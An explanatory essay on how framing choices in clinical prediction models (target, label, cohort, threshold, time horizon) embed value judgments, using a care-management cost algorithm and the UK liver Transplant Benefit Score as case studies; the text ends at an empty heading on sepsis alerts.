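# Human judgments hidden in how clinical AI problems are framed, and how they fail

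## From a medical aim to a prediction task

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate things about patients that staff cannot yet observe or have no time to work out, such as who will deteriorate overnight or who should see a specialist soonest. Many of these systems are prediction models, which take recorded information about a patient and return a number, usually the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer an event within a set period. Developers build these models by machine learning, in which a program searches past records for patterns that link the information to the outcome.

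Before that search can start, people have to turn the medical aim into a task that a model can learn. They choose the outcome to predict (the target), where in the records to find it (the label), which patients' records to use, the inputs and the categories. Researchers call this work problem formulation. The usual tests of a model begin only after these choices. A test of accuracy compares predictions with the outcome that the developers chose, so it can't show whether they chose well.

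### One aim, several possible datasets

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with long-term illnesses and money for a nurse who can phone patients, visit them at home and sort out their medicines. The director asks a data scientist for a model to "find patients who need extra help".

No database has a column for need, so the data scientist must choose a target, which is what the model should ideally predict for the decision at hand. The patients who need help could be those at most risk of getting worse, or those for whom a nurse would make the most difference. A man with advanced heart failure who already sees a cardiologist every month would rank near the top of a list ordered by risk, though a nurse may have little to add to his care. A woman who has just started insulin and does not understand the doses would rank higher on a list ordered by benefit. Suppose the clinic chooses risk because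 benefit is harder to estimate, since nobody has recorded how the same patient fares both with and without a nurse.

The next choice is the label, the recorded value that developers train the model to predict. The clinic picks an unplanned hospital admission within twelve months because the local hospital already sends it the dates. Admission is a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for a target nobody can observe directly (some American programmes have used the cost of care in the same role). It is a reasonable proxy, but it only counts people who reach a hospital. A mother who stays at home with a bad chest because nobody else can mind her children gets the same label as a patient who stayed well. If this happens more often in one group of patients than in another, the model will underestimate that group's need. This is called label choice bias, where the label departs from the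 target more for some groups than for others. A yearly questionnaire about pain and daily tasks would catch some of the people whom admissions miss, but it would cost money and put patients who read poorly or never answer at a disadvantage.

Past care also affects the label. If a nurse kept frail patients out of hospital, their records show no admissions, and a model trained on those records will rate similar patients as low risk. This effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes is called decision dependency. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether language models account for it when they formulate prediction tasks.

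The data scientist would like to train only on patients with at least three visits in the past two years, because a short record gives a model little information. That rule defines the cohort, the set of patients whose records the developers use to train or test the model. The model will fit people who attend regularly, but the rule leaves out people who work shifts, have recently moved or avoid doctors, and some of them may be the patients the director had in mind. Using everyone on the register would include them, but their predictions would be less reliable and the model's overall score would probably be worse.

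A model's inputs are the information it receives about each patient. The easiest to obtain are diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and past visits, because the clinic already collects them for its own reasons. Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* that the needs of reporting, communication and billing shape much of the data that health care produces. The clinic could also ask whether a patient lives alone or needs an interpreter. Isolated patients would probably benefit from the question, but staff would have to find time to ask it and some patients would rather not say.

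The data scientist must also choose categories. A thousand patients are too few for a model to learn from thousands of diagnosis codes, so the data scientist groups the codes. If one group called "mental illness" holds both mild anxiety and schizophrenia, the few patients with schizophrenia are given something close to the average risk of a larger and healthier group, and they miss out on calls from the nurse. Finer groups would correct this, but each would hold so few patients that its risk estimate would vary by chance. The outcome needs categories as well. A yes-or-no label treats one night of observation the same as six weeks in intensive care, whereas a count of days in hospital distinguishes them. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites work by Black and colleagues on a similar choice in tax auditing, where predicting the amount of misreported tax, instead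 of whether it passed a set sum, greatly changed who was selected for audit.

### What the performance figures measure

The trained model gives every patient a risk between 0 and 100%. The clinic also needs a threshold, the risk above which the system triggers an alert or an action, and provisionally chooses 20%. To test the model, the clinic runs it for a year without acting on its predictions. In that year, 100 of the 1,000 patients have an unplanned admission.

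| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 20% or more) | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 flagged patients, 70 were admitted to hospital, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 35%. Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged, here 70 out of 100. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it did not flag, 770 out of 900, or about 86%. Accuracy is 84%, lower than the 90% that a model would achieve by flagging nobody.

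Unlike these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change with the threshold, which is one reason for its popularity. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the clinic's 90,000 possible pairs of one admitted and one non-admitted patient, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the admitted patient had the higher score in 76,500. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because only the order of the scores counts, but the risks would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk. They conclude that no AUROC value is high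 enough to show that a model is useful.

The division by 100 ruins calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% are later admitted. Even a well-calibrated model that ranks patients well can give mostly false alerts if the outcome is uncommon or the threshold is low. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a paper on deaths in neurological intensive care, reports acceptable calibration, yet nearly 70% of the patients its model classed as high risk survived to discharge. The paper warns against using its high-risk threshold to limit anyone's treatment.

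None of this affects the label. If the model gave the mother with the bad chest a low risk, she is one of the 770 patients in the table whom it classified correctly.

Let B be the benefit of calling a patient who would otherwise be admitted, and C the loss from calling one who would not. For a patient with risk p, the average benefit of a call is p × B and the average loss is (1 − p) × C. The call is worth making when the benefit is at least as large as the loss, so the threshold for p is C / (C + B). If the clinic thinks one useful call makes up for four wasted ones, then B = 4C and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

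Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a risk threshold for the ovarian cancer model in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They set the harm of a false alarm at 5 and the benefit of a detected cancer at 80, on a scale of severe illness and death, which gives a threshold of 6%. At that threshold, the model flagged 98% of the cancers, and 64% of the women it flagged had cancer. A threshold of 31% produced the fewest total errors. At 31%, 80% of the flagged women had cancer, but the model flagged only 88% of the cancers. Someone who prefers 31% because it minimises errors has assumed that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary intervention.

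Clinicians do not agree on these weights either. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with doctors from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for the decision between conservative and advanced surgery. Habit also influences the choice of threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes how guidelines favour memorable round numbers, which puts patients who fall between the round number and a better threshold at extra risk. In the clinic, a threshold of 10% would reach some of the 30 patients the model missed, but the nurse would have more people to call and less time for each. If she only has time for 100 patients, whoever set the budget has in effect set the threshold.

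### Technical choices and value judgments

A technical choice is one that evidence can settle once people agree on the aim. Examples are deciding which of two algorithms better predicts admissions and whether to trust the hospital's dates. A value judgment concerns what is worth aiming for, or how much one person's loss should count against another's gain, and more data will not settle it.

Most framing choices are both statistical decisions and value judgments. Shortening the prediction window from twelve months to 30 days would leave the data scientist with far fewer admissions to learn from. It would also direct the nurse towards people in crisis and away from people whose slow decline she might have prevented. A data scientist who picks twelve months "to get enough events" is also deciding whom the nurse will try to help, quite possibly without noticing. The two parts are easier to separate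 in the threshold, because the formula is arithmetic, while B and C are judgments about harm, informed by evidence where there is any.

The idea that these are problems of measurement comes from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; conference version 2021), which applies methods from the social sciences to computer systems. In their vocabulary, need is a construct, an abstraction that people cannot observe and must infer from things they can. "Admitted within twelve months" is one operationalisation of need, meaning one way of inferring it. Every operationalisation rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state and test them before anyone uses the results. They ask about reliability (whether the measurement stays the same if the patient's need has not changed) and about seven aspects of validity.

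For the clinic, these aspects become fairly ordinary questions. Face validity is whether the list looks plausible to a doctor who knows the patients. Content validity is whether admissions cover all of need and nothing else; they leave out pain and loneliness. To check convergent validity, the clinic would compare the measure with one it already trusts, such as a nurse's assessment. To check discriminant validity, it would test whether the measure is partly picking up something else, such as distance from the hospital. Predictive validity is whether the measure is linked to related facts that played no part in it, such as later loss of mobility. Hypothesis validity is whether the measure supports substantive ideas about need, such as that it rises with poverty. Consequential validity is about what happens to people once the clinic acts on the scores. Jacobs and Wallach treat all this as a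 matter of degree that calls for argument. They also warn that agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring. A second model trained on admissions would agree with the clinic's own but miss the same needs.

Jacobs and Wallach's framework also helps to sort out disagreements. If two doctors both want to reach the patients in most danger but disagree about whether to measure danger by admissions or questionnaires, they are arguing about measurement. If one wants to reach the patients in most danger and the other those who would benefit, they are arguing about values. Jacobs and Wallach think arguments about values should be held openly, because mathematics makes them harder for the people affected to follow. They acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of disagreement isn't sharp, since values also enter into measurement.

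Nearly every choice may carry values, but no clinic can debate each group of diagnosis codes. To find out which choices matter, a team can often build two defensible versions of the task and compare the resulting lists of patients. If the lists barely differ, the choice matters little, but if they differ a lot, someone accountable for the patients should make it. This comparison is a simple form of formulation audit, which checks the framing choices rather than how well the model fits its label.

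### How teams choose in practice

The statistician David Hand wrote in 1994 that turning a client's problem into a statistical question is among the hardest parts of an analysis. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, made everyday problem formulation a subject for ethics by observing how one company did it. One of them spent six months on a data science team at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the team used credit scores instead. Because the business analysts believed that approval became much likelier above 500, the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The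 company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, recorded as ranges that often included 500. The models did little better than chance on people near that score, and the project stopped.

Passi and Barocas call this a negotiated translation, and they show that the ethical problem changed along with the task. Matching people to the dealers most likely to finance them gives more people a chance, but it repeats any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cut at 500 might lead dealers to consider people they used to pass over, but it discards everyone below. Which is fairer depends on which aim comes first. The team never debated the choice in those terms, and was influenced much more by the data it already had and the price of getting more. Testing would not have exposed a bad choice of label, they add, because when the training and test data contain the same mislabelling, the performance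 figures show only how well a model predicts the label.

That example came from one company in one line of business, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar habits in medicine. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, they interviewed fifteen data scientists, seven in health care and eight in education, about how they had decided what to predict. Bricolage is Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand, which describes the interviewees' accounts well. The interviewees weighed five criteria: validity, meaning whether the model captures the concept they care about; predictive performance; simplicity; portability, or how easily another institution could use the same definition; and the resources required. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one in education used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should continue. They were more willing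 to compromise on validity, which has no such single number, especially when they thought the stakes were low.

A health care researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the biological markers in the data. Some of those markers were also close to the definition of the new outcome, so it is unclear how much the model really predicted. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the researcher said the flaw would have mattered more in a tool for patients. It should matter more there, because a model of kidney decline is not much use to a diabetic patient whose main danger is a heart attack.

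Another interviewee, a data scientist, worked on a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, in which gluten provokes the immune system to damage the gut. An early version predicted test results with good accuracy, but the data scientist then realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. Such labels, which exist only for patients whom someone decided to test or treat, are called selective labels. Good accuracy on these patients was little evidence that the model would work on the clinic's patients in general. The team looked for a way round this, found none and abandoned the project. The data scientist learned only later of biostatistical methods that suited the problem. The performance figures had not revealed the flaw, and a less careful data scientist might well have gone ahead. It is hard to estimate how many do from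 interviews with fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own professional networks.

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, looked at teams that did go ahead. They searched for articles from January 2023 to June 2024 about decision-support models that use the free text in patient records, and ten articles met their conditions. For each they worked out the ideal target from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the variable that the developers had used. In three the two did not match:

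- Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria. They trained on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, since relabelling the records would have taken too long.
- De Hond and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect depression earlier in cancer patients, because doctors often miss it. The patients whose depression doctors had missed were in the training data as "no depression".
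- Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to direct people with low back pain to the best treatment. Their data showed where doctors had referred patients, with no follow-up to show whether the treatment had worked.

All three teams discussed the problem in their articles. In Kernahan and colleagues' reading, the projects continued because their goals changed. The referral and depression projects had set out to make decisions both better and faster. The data could not support better decisions, but automation might still save time, so efficiency became the justification. Neither article asked whether faster decisions were worth having if they were no better. The back pain team could still study a technical question, whether adding text from the records improves prediction. Any label can be used to test that, provided both models use the same one. Trying something new could also earn scientific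 credit, whether or not the tool helped patients.

The summaries then omitted these limits. The abstract on back pain still mentioned "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model could not do. Kernahan and colleagues found the other two descriptions accurate but misleading, because they omitted that the referral labels departed from the guidelines and that the depression model had learned to find only diagnosed cases. Kernahan and colleagues caution that three articles out of ten is not an estimate of how common this is. The other seven may have similar problems, since the review relied on the published texts without full access to the data.

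The two studies draw different lessons. Kernahan and colleagues want the clinical goal to determine what data a project collects. Anadria and colleagues similarly object to "problem-shopping", in which developers search the data they already have for something to predict. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that most teams will ever have the money to collect data for the purpose, and they fear that fixing the target before any modelling would prevent the tinkering that sometimes finds a better one. Guerdan and Kernahan and their colleagues do agree that a team should set some standards before it starts. Guerdan and colleagues propose a minimum for each criterion, including validity, and Kernahan and colleagues want a written statement of what would count as failure. In the coeliac project, the decision to stop depended on one person noticing who had been tested.

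## Choosing what to predict: cost for need, five-year survival for benefit

American health systems run real versions of the clinic's nurse scheme, called high-risk care management. Patients with complicated illnesses get a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that ranks patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest. They had the scores together with the inputs, the label and the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product.

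### Cost as a stand-in for need

The patients came from the primary care practices of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of those in the main analysis, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. All had insurance. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor background from the records and asked whether the patient would benefit from joining.

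The software used the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers left out race and chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration by taking Black and White patients with the same score and comparing what happened to them. If R is the score and Y is some outcome, the model is calibrated across the two groups when the average of Y is the same for both at every value of R:

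E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The answer depends on which outcome Y stands for. The model did well when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the model did badly when Y was illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 26.3% more active chronic conditions on average than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

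A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at physical measurements. At the same score, Black patients' blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that such differences correspond to differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

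The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs and child care that make it hard to attend appointments, and a long-standing distrust of medicine. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. A model that predicts spending accurately has to reproduce these differences in spending, which makes this a clear example of label choice bias.

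The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with White patients who are equally ill. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

The researchers ran a simulation to show how the gap affected places in the programme. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure the disparity in the original scores, not the effect of retraining the model.

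### Three models that differ only in their label

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models in the same way, again without race, on a random two-thirds of the sample, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

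| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar. That overstates the similarity a little, since the patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of the spending and about 40% more of the illness than those selected by the cost model. Still, someone comparing these figures could have defended any of the labels, and would have had no reason to expect the share of Black patients to nearly double from one label to another. A hospital that judged the models by how well they predicted spending, as the industry did,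 would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they might have corrected the ranking. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. The researchers compared this with a simulated programme that drew patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's real enrolment rate. The simulated programme was 18.3% Black, a difference chance could easily explain (P = 0.83). If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%. A programme of the same size that ignored the original scores and took the patients with the worst predicted health would have been 29.2% Black. It would also have covered 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.3% for the real programme. The simulations leave out administrative rules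 and anything doctors knew that was not in the records, so some of the doctors' choices may have been better than they look.

### The case for the cost label

The developers had reasons for choosing cost. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients plausibly offer the most savings. Insurers record costs carefully, while there is no single agreed measure of health. Predicting cost was also standard. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

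The financial argument for predicting total cost is weaker than it seems. Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that these programmes do not lower costs overall. They prevent crises that would have ended in hospital but raise spending on primary care and help at home. On that evidence, even a manager who cared only about money should prefer avoidable cost to total cost as the label. In the experiment, that change alone raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

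The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, Fierce Healthcare quotes a statement in which the company thanked the researchers for confirming that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost". This was accurate, but the researchers had objected to choosing cost as the thing to predict. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called their conclusion "misleading", saying hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information and, above all, with the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures from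 this hospital provide little support for that defence.

The company was more cooperative in private and repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the model's label with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This shows that a developer can remove much of the disparity without a new statistical technique. But the new label partly measured health, so a test that counts chronic conditions was likely to favour it. The figure also comes from past data, so it does not show how much more care Black patients received afterwards.

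It is unclear how many programmes still rank patients by predicted cost. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, cites a 2025 survey across 16 American states in which more than four in five health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes such as detecting fraud and deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. A model's purpose does not show which label its developers used. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast interview with Obermeyer, KFF was still asking how far the industry had come since 2019.

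### Need is not the same as benefit

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost measures need better, but it still ranks patients by need rather than by benefit. Health systems, like the clinic, find benefit harder to estimate than need. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, they therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

Let p₀ be a patient's risk of an emergency admission without a nurse and p₁ the risk with one. Need is p₀, and benefit is p₀ − p₁. The two produce the same ranking only if the difference grows as p₀ grows. Suppose a nurse could reduce one patient's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%. The first patient ranks higher by need, but the second benefits three times as much. The man with heart failure who already saw a cardiologist every month was like the first patient. Obermeyer and colleagues report the assumption that patients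 with the greatest need benefit most, but do not test it, so a model with a perfectly fair measure of need could still send nurses to the wrong patients.

Testing it requires trials or careful comparisons of similar patients with and without the programme, and few organisations that run such programmes have either. Liver transplantation is a more promising place to estimate benefit directly, because a transplant has a large effect and a national registry records who received one and how long each patient lived.

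### How the UK scores a liver transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographic zone. Within each centre, doctors chose patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a national list for most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. A computer now ranks the patients for each liver by Transplant Benefit Score.

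Planners compared three aims before making the change. Allocation by need favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, allocation by utility favours the patient who would live longest with one, and allocation by benefit favours the patient whose life a transplant would extend most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that planners simulated all three against the existing system, and that allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life to the population as a whole.

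NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, sets out the calculation. One statistical model estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and another estimates how long the same patient would survive after receiving the particular liver on offer. Both stop at five years. Write S₀(t) for the chance that the patient is alive after t years without a transplant, S₁(t) for the chance with one, and H for the horizon, the last moment at which survival counts. The expected time lived up to H is the area under each curve, so the score is in effect

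B(H) = ∫₀ᴴ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, with H = 5 years.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The original version of the score used data from 4,827 registrations and 3,484 transplants between 2006 and 2012, and had separate models for patients with and without liver cancer.

### The five-year horizon

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), trace the choice of five years to convenience, quoting the explanation that five-year follow-up data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Even five-year survival was hard to estimate for patients on the waiting list, because most die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two years. NHS Blood and Transplant found so little information beyond that point that in 2021 it proposed to estimate the rest of the survival curve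 from published studies and other registries.

When benefit is measured over a five-year horizon, only the years before that horizon count. Suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live with and without a transplant. A woman of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. A man of 62 would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one.

| Horizon | Her score | His score | First offer |
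|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Him |
| 10 years | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Him |
| 14 years | 14 − 3 = 11 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Tie |
| 20 years | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Her |
| No limit | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Her |

Extending the horizon from five years to ten doesn't change the order. As long as both patients would outlive the horizon with a new liver, they get the same credit for the transplant, so only their survival without it determines who ranks higher. The order reverses once the horizon passes 14 years, two years after the man would die with a transplant. With real patients the change would be gradual, because the models predict probabilities.

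The real score behaves much like the top row. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, and Narayanan and colleagues calculate that this gives most groups an expected survival of around 4.5 years out of a possible five. Because this figure varies so little, the ranking depends almost entirely on how long people would live without a transplant. The planners chose to rank patients by benefit rather than need, but the five-year horizon means the score still largely measures need. Younger patients lose out because their predicted survival on the waiting list is longer.

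In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the planners through official channels that a five-year limit would understate how much younger patients stood to gain. The group also objected that children had priority for some livers while young adults would have to compete with everybody else, and that long waits would damage the careers and family lives young adults were still building. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the planners kept the limit.

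A *Financial Times* investigation brought the issue to public attention in November 2023. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned of the score by accident and found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. According to TechInformed, the BBC used NHS figures to show that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

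NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was wrong to say that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score, and that such claims could worry patients needlessly. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver that way, which disproves the claim, and another 285 had received one by other routes. Judging whether young adults were at a disadvantage also requires knowing how many were waiting, and the organisation's figures for the scheme's first year give only a partial answer. Of 205 registered patients aged 17 to 39, 91 (44%) received one of the livers in its analysis, compared with 55% of those aged 60 to 69. The gap is much smaller than the newspaper coverage would suggest, though some of the 91 may not have come top of the ranking.

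There is also a reasonable argument for offering the liver to the 62-year-old man. He has only one year to wait for another liver, while the woman has three. If livers arrive often enough, treating him first may save both of them. The argument fails if there is always another older patient with a more urgent need, because she would then have to become desperately ill before getting a liver. Whether that happens depends on the supply of livers and who else is on the list, and scoring a single pair of patients accounts for neither.

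A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest first either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026) compares patients who received transplants with patients who did not, over a period well beyond five years. Transplant patients gained 4.93 years of survival at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 at 70 and over. The youngest group gained less than the middle-aged because they lived 7.64 years on average without a transplant. This method also has a cut-off, which may explain part of the result because it excludes the later decades of a young person's life, when much of the gain would occur. Doctors also chose who received the transplants, so patients were not assigned to the two groups at random.

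A disagreement about values lies behind the missing data. Under a five-year limit, the goals of adding years of life and preventing deaths on the waiting list mostly favor the same patient. Over 20 or 30 years the two goals diverge, and someone has to decide whether a liver should go to a person who will die this year without it or to one who could live another four decades with it. Better follow-up would make the estimates for both patients more precise, but someone would still have to choose between them.

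### Patients with liver cancer

Patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the first version of the score in its first three years, leaving aside a suspension during the pandemic, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to the *Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023). These patients were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). To find out why, Attia and colleagues took simulated patients with chronic liver disease and gave them cancer as well. This lowered their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer.

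No doctor would believe that, but the records could produce it because surgeons usually list cancer patients while their livers still work fairly well. In the data behind the first version, the median bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, was 21 µmol/l for patients with cancer and 57 for the others, and 96% of the cancer patients were living at home, compared with 83% of the others. The developers also fitted separate models to the two groups, so nothing ensured that the predictions would make sense when compared for the same patient with and without a tumour.

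A more obscure choice made things worse. The waiting-list models included the year a patient registered, so the developers had to assign new patients to one of the years in the data. They used the earliest as the baseline, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. In a companion paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated the allocation of 559 livers among 1,194 patients, using different baseline years and different cohorts. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, but they ranked first for between 2% and 24% of the livers, depending on these settings. Choosing a baseline year looks like a technical detail, and it's doubtful that anyone had thought of it as a decision about people with cancer.

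The working group that reviewed the simulations had to judge which result was right, because prediction alone could not settle the question. It rejected versions that put cancer patients first for under a tenth of livers, and versions that put them first more often than their share of the list. One rejected version would have produced an estimated 4,131 years of life for the patients in the simulation, with 51 deaths or removals. The version the group recommended produced an estimated 3,886 years, with 48 deaths or removals, and put a cancer patient first for 15% of livers. If the estimates are right, the group gave up about 6% of the years of life for fairer access and slightly fewer deaths or removals. That choice is defensible, but it departs from the simple aim of maximising life-years. The estimates rest on one of the survival models being compared, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

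The correction, introduced in 2022, disadvantaged younger patients. Cancer patients tend to be older, and in the recommended simulation patients aged 17 to 39 received 78 livers, compared with 91 in practice. Patients aged 60 to 69 received 240, compared with 208 in practice. The working group accepted this shift towards older patients as a result of treating cancer patients more equitably.

Surgeons and physicians from Leeds and London defended the scheme in the *Lancet* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. An American study, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients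 with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, partly supports giving cancer patients lower priority. It concludes that individual cancer patients did gain from a transplant, but that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from the same liver because their own livers were in a worse state. So a low rank for many cancer patients may be correct. But Attia and colleagues found that the model reached this ranking partly through a prediction that cannot be true, and a model with that error will also misplace the cancer patients who do need a liver soon.

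### The policy now in force

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in effect since 3 October 2025, keeps the score but reduces its inputs from 28 to 22, 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor. Age is still included. The score ranks adults and larger children waiting for a planned transplant because of chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Patients in immediate danger come before them, as do some who have rare childhood cancers or need several organs. When a liver reaches the planned list, the computer offers it by score with 90% probability, and with 10% probability offers it to patients with less typical liver conditions, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a transplant centre, whose doctors choose the patient. Younger adults with low scores therefore have other ways to get a liver, depending on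 their diagnosis and where they are treated.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies for the effect on young patients. NHS Blood and Transplant could collect longer follow-up data, require recipients' ages to match a distribution society has agreed on, or remove age from the inputs. They like the last option least, because removing a sensitive input is usually ineffective and sometimes makes matters worse. Here, even without age as an input, the five-year horizon would still cap the benefit counted for a patient with decades to live.

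They also think that public discussion of the score has concentrated on its inputs, although the target often matters more for fairness. The 2025 policy also describes the inputs in more detail than the target. It lists all 22 inputs and has the computer calculate scores to five decimal places to separate nearly tied patients, but it defines benefit only as a difference in "expected survival". A patient who reads the policy can learn that blood sodium affects the score, but not how many years of survival count towards it.

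## Defining the disease: sepsis alerts

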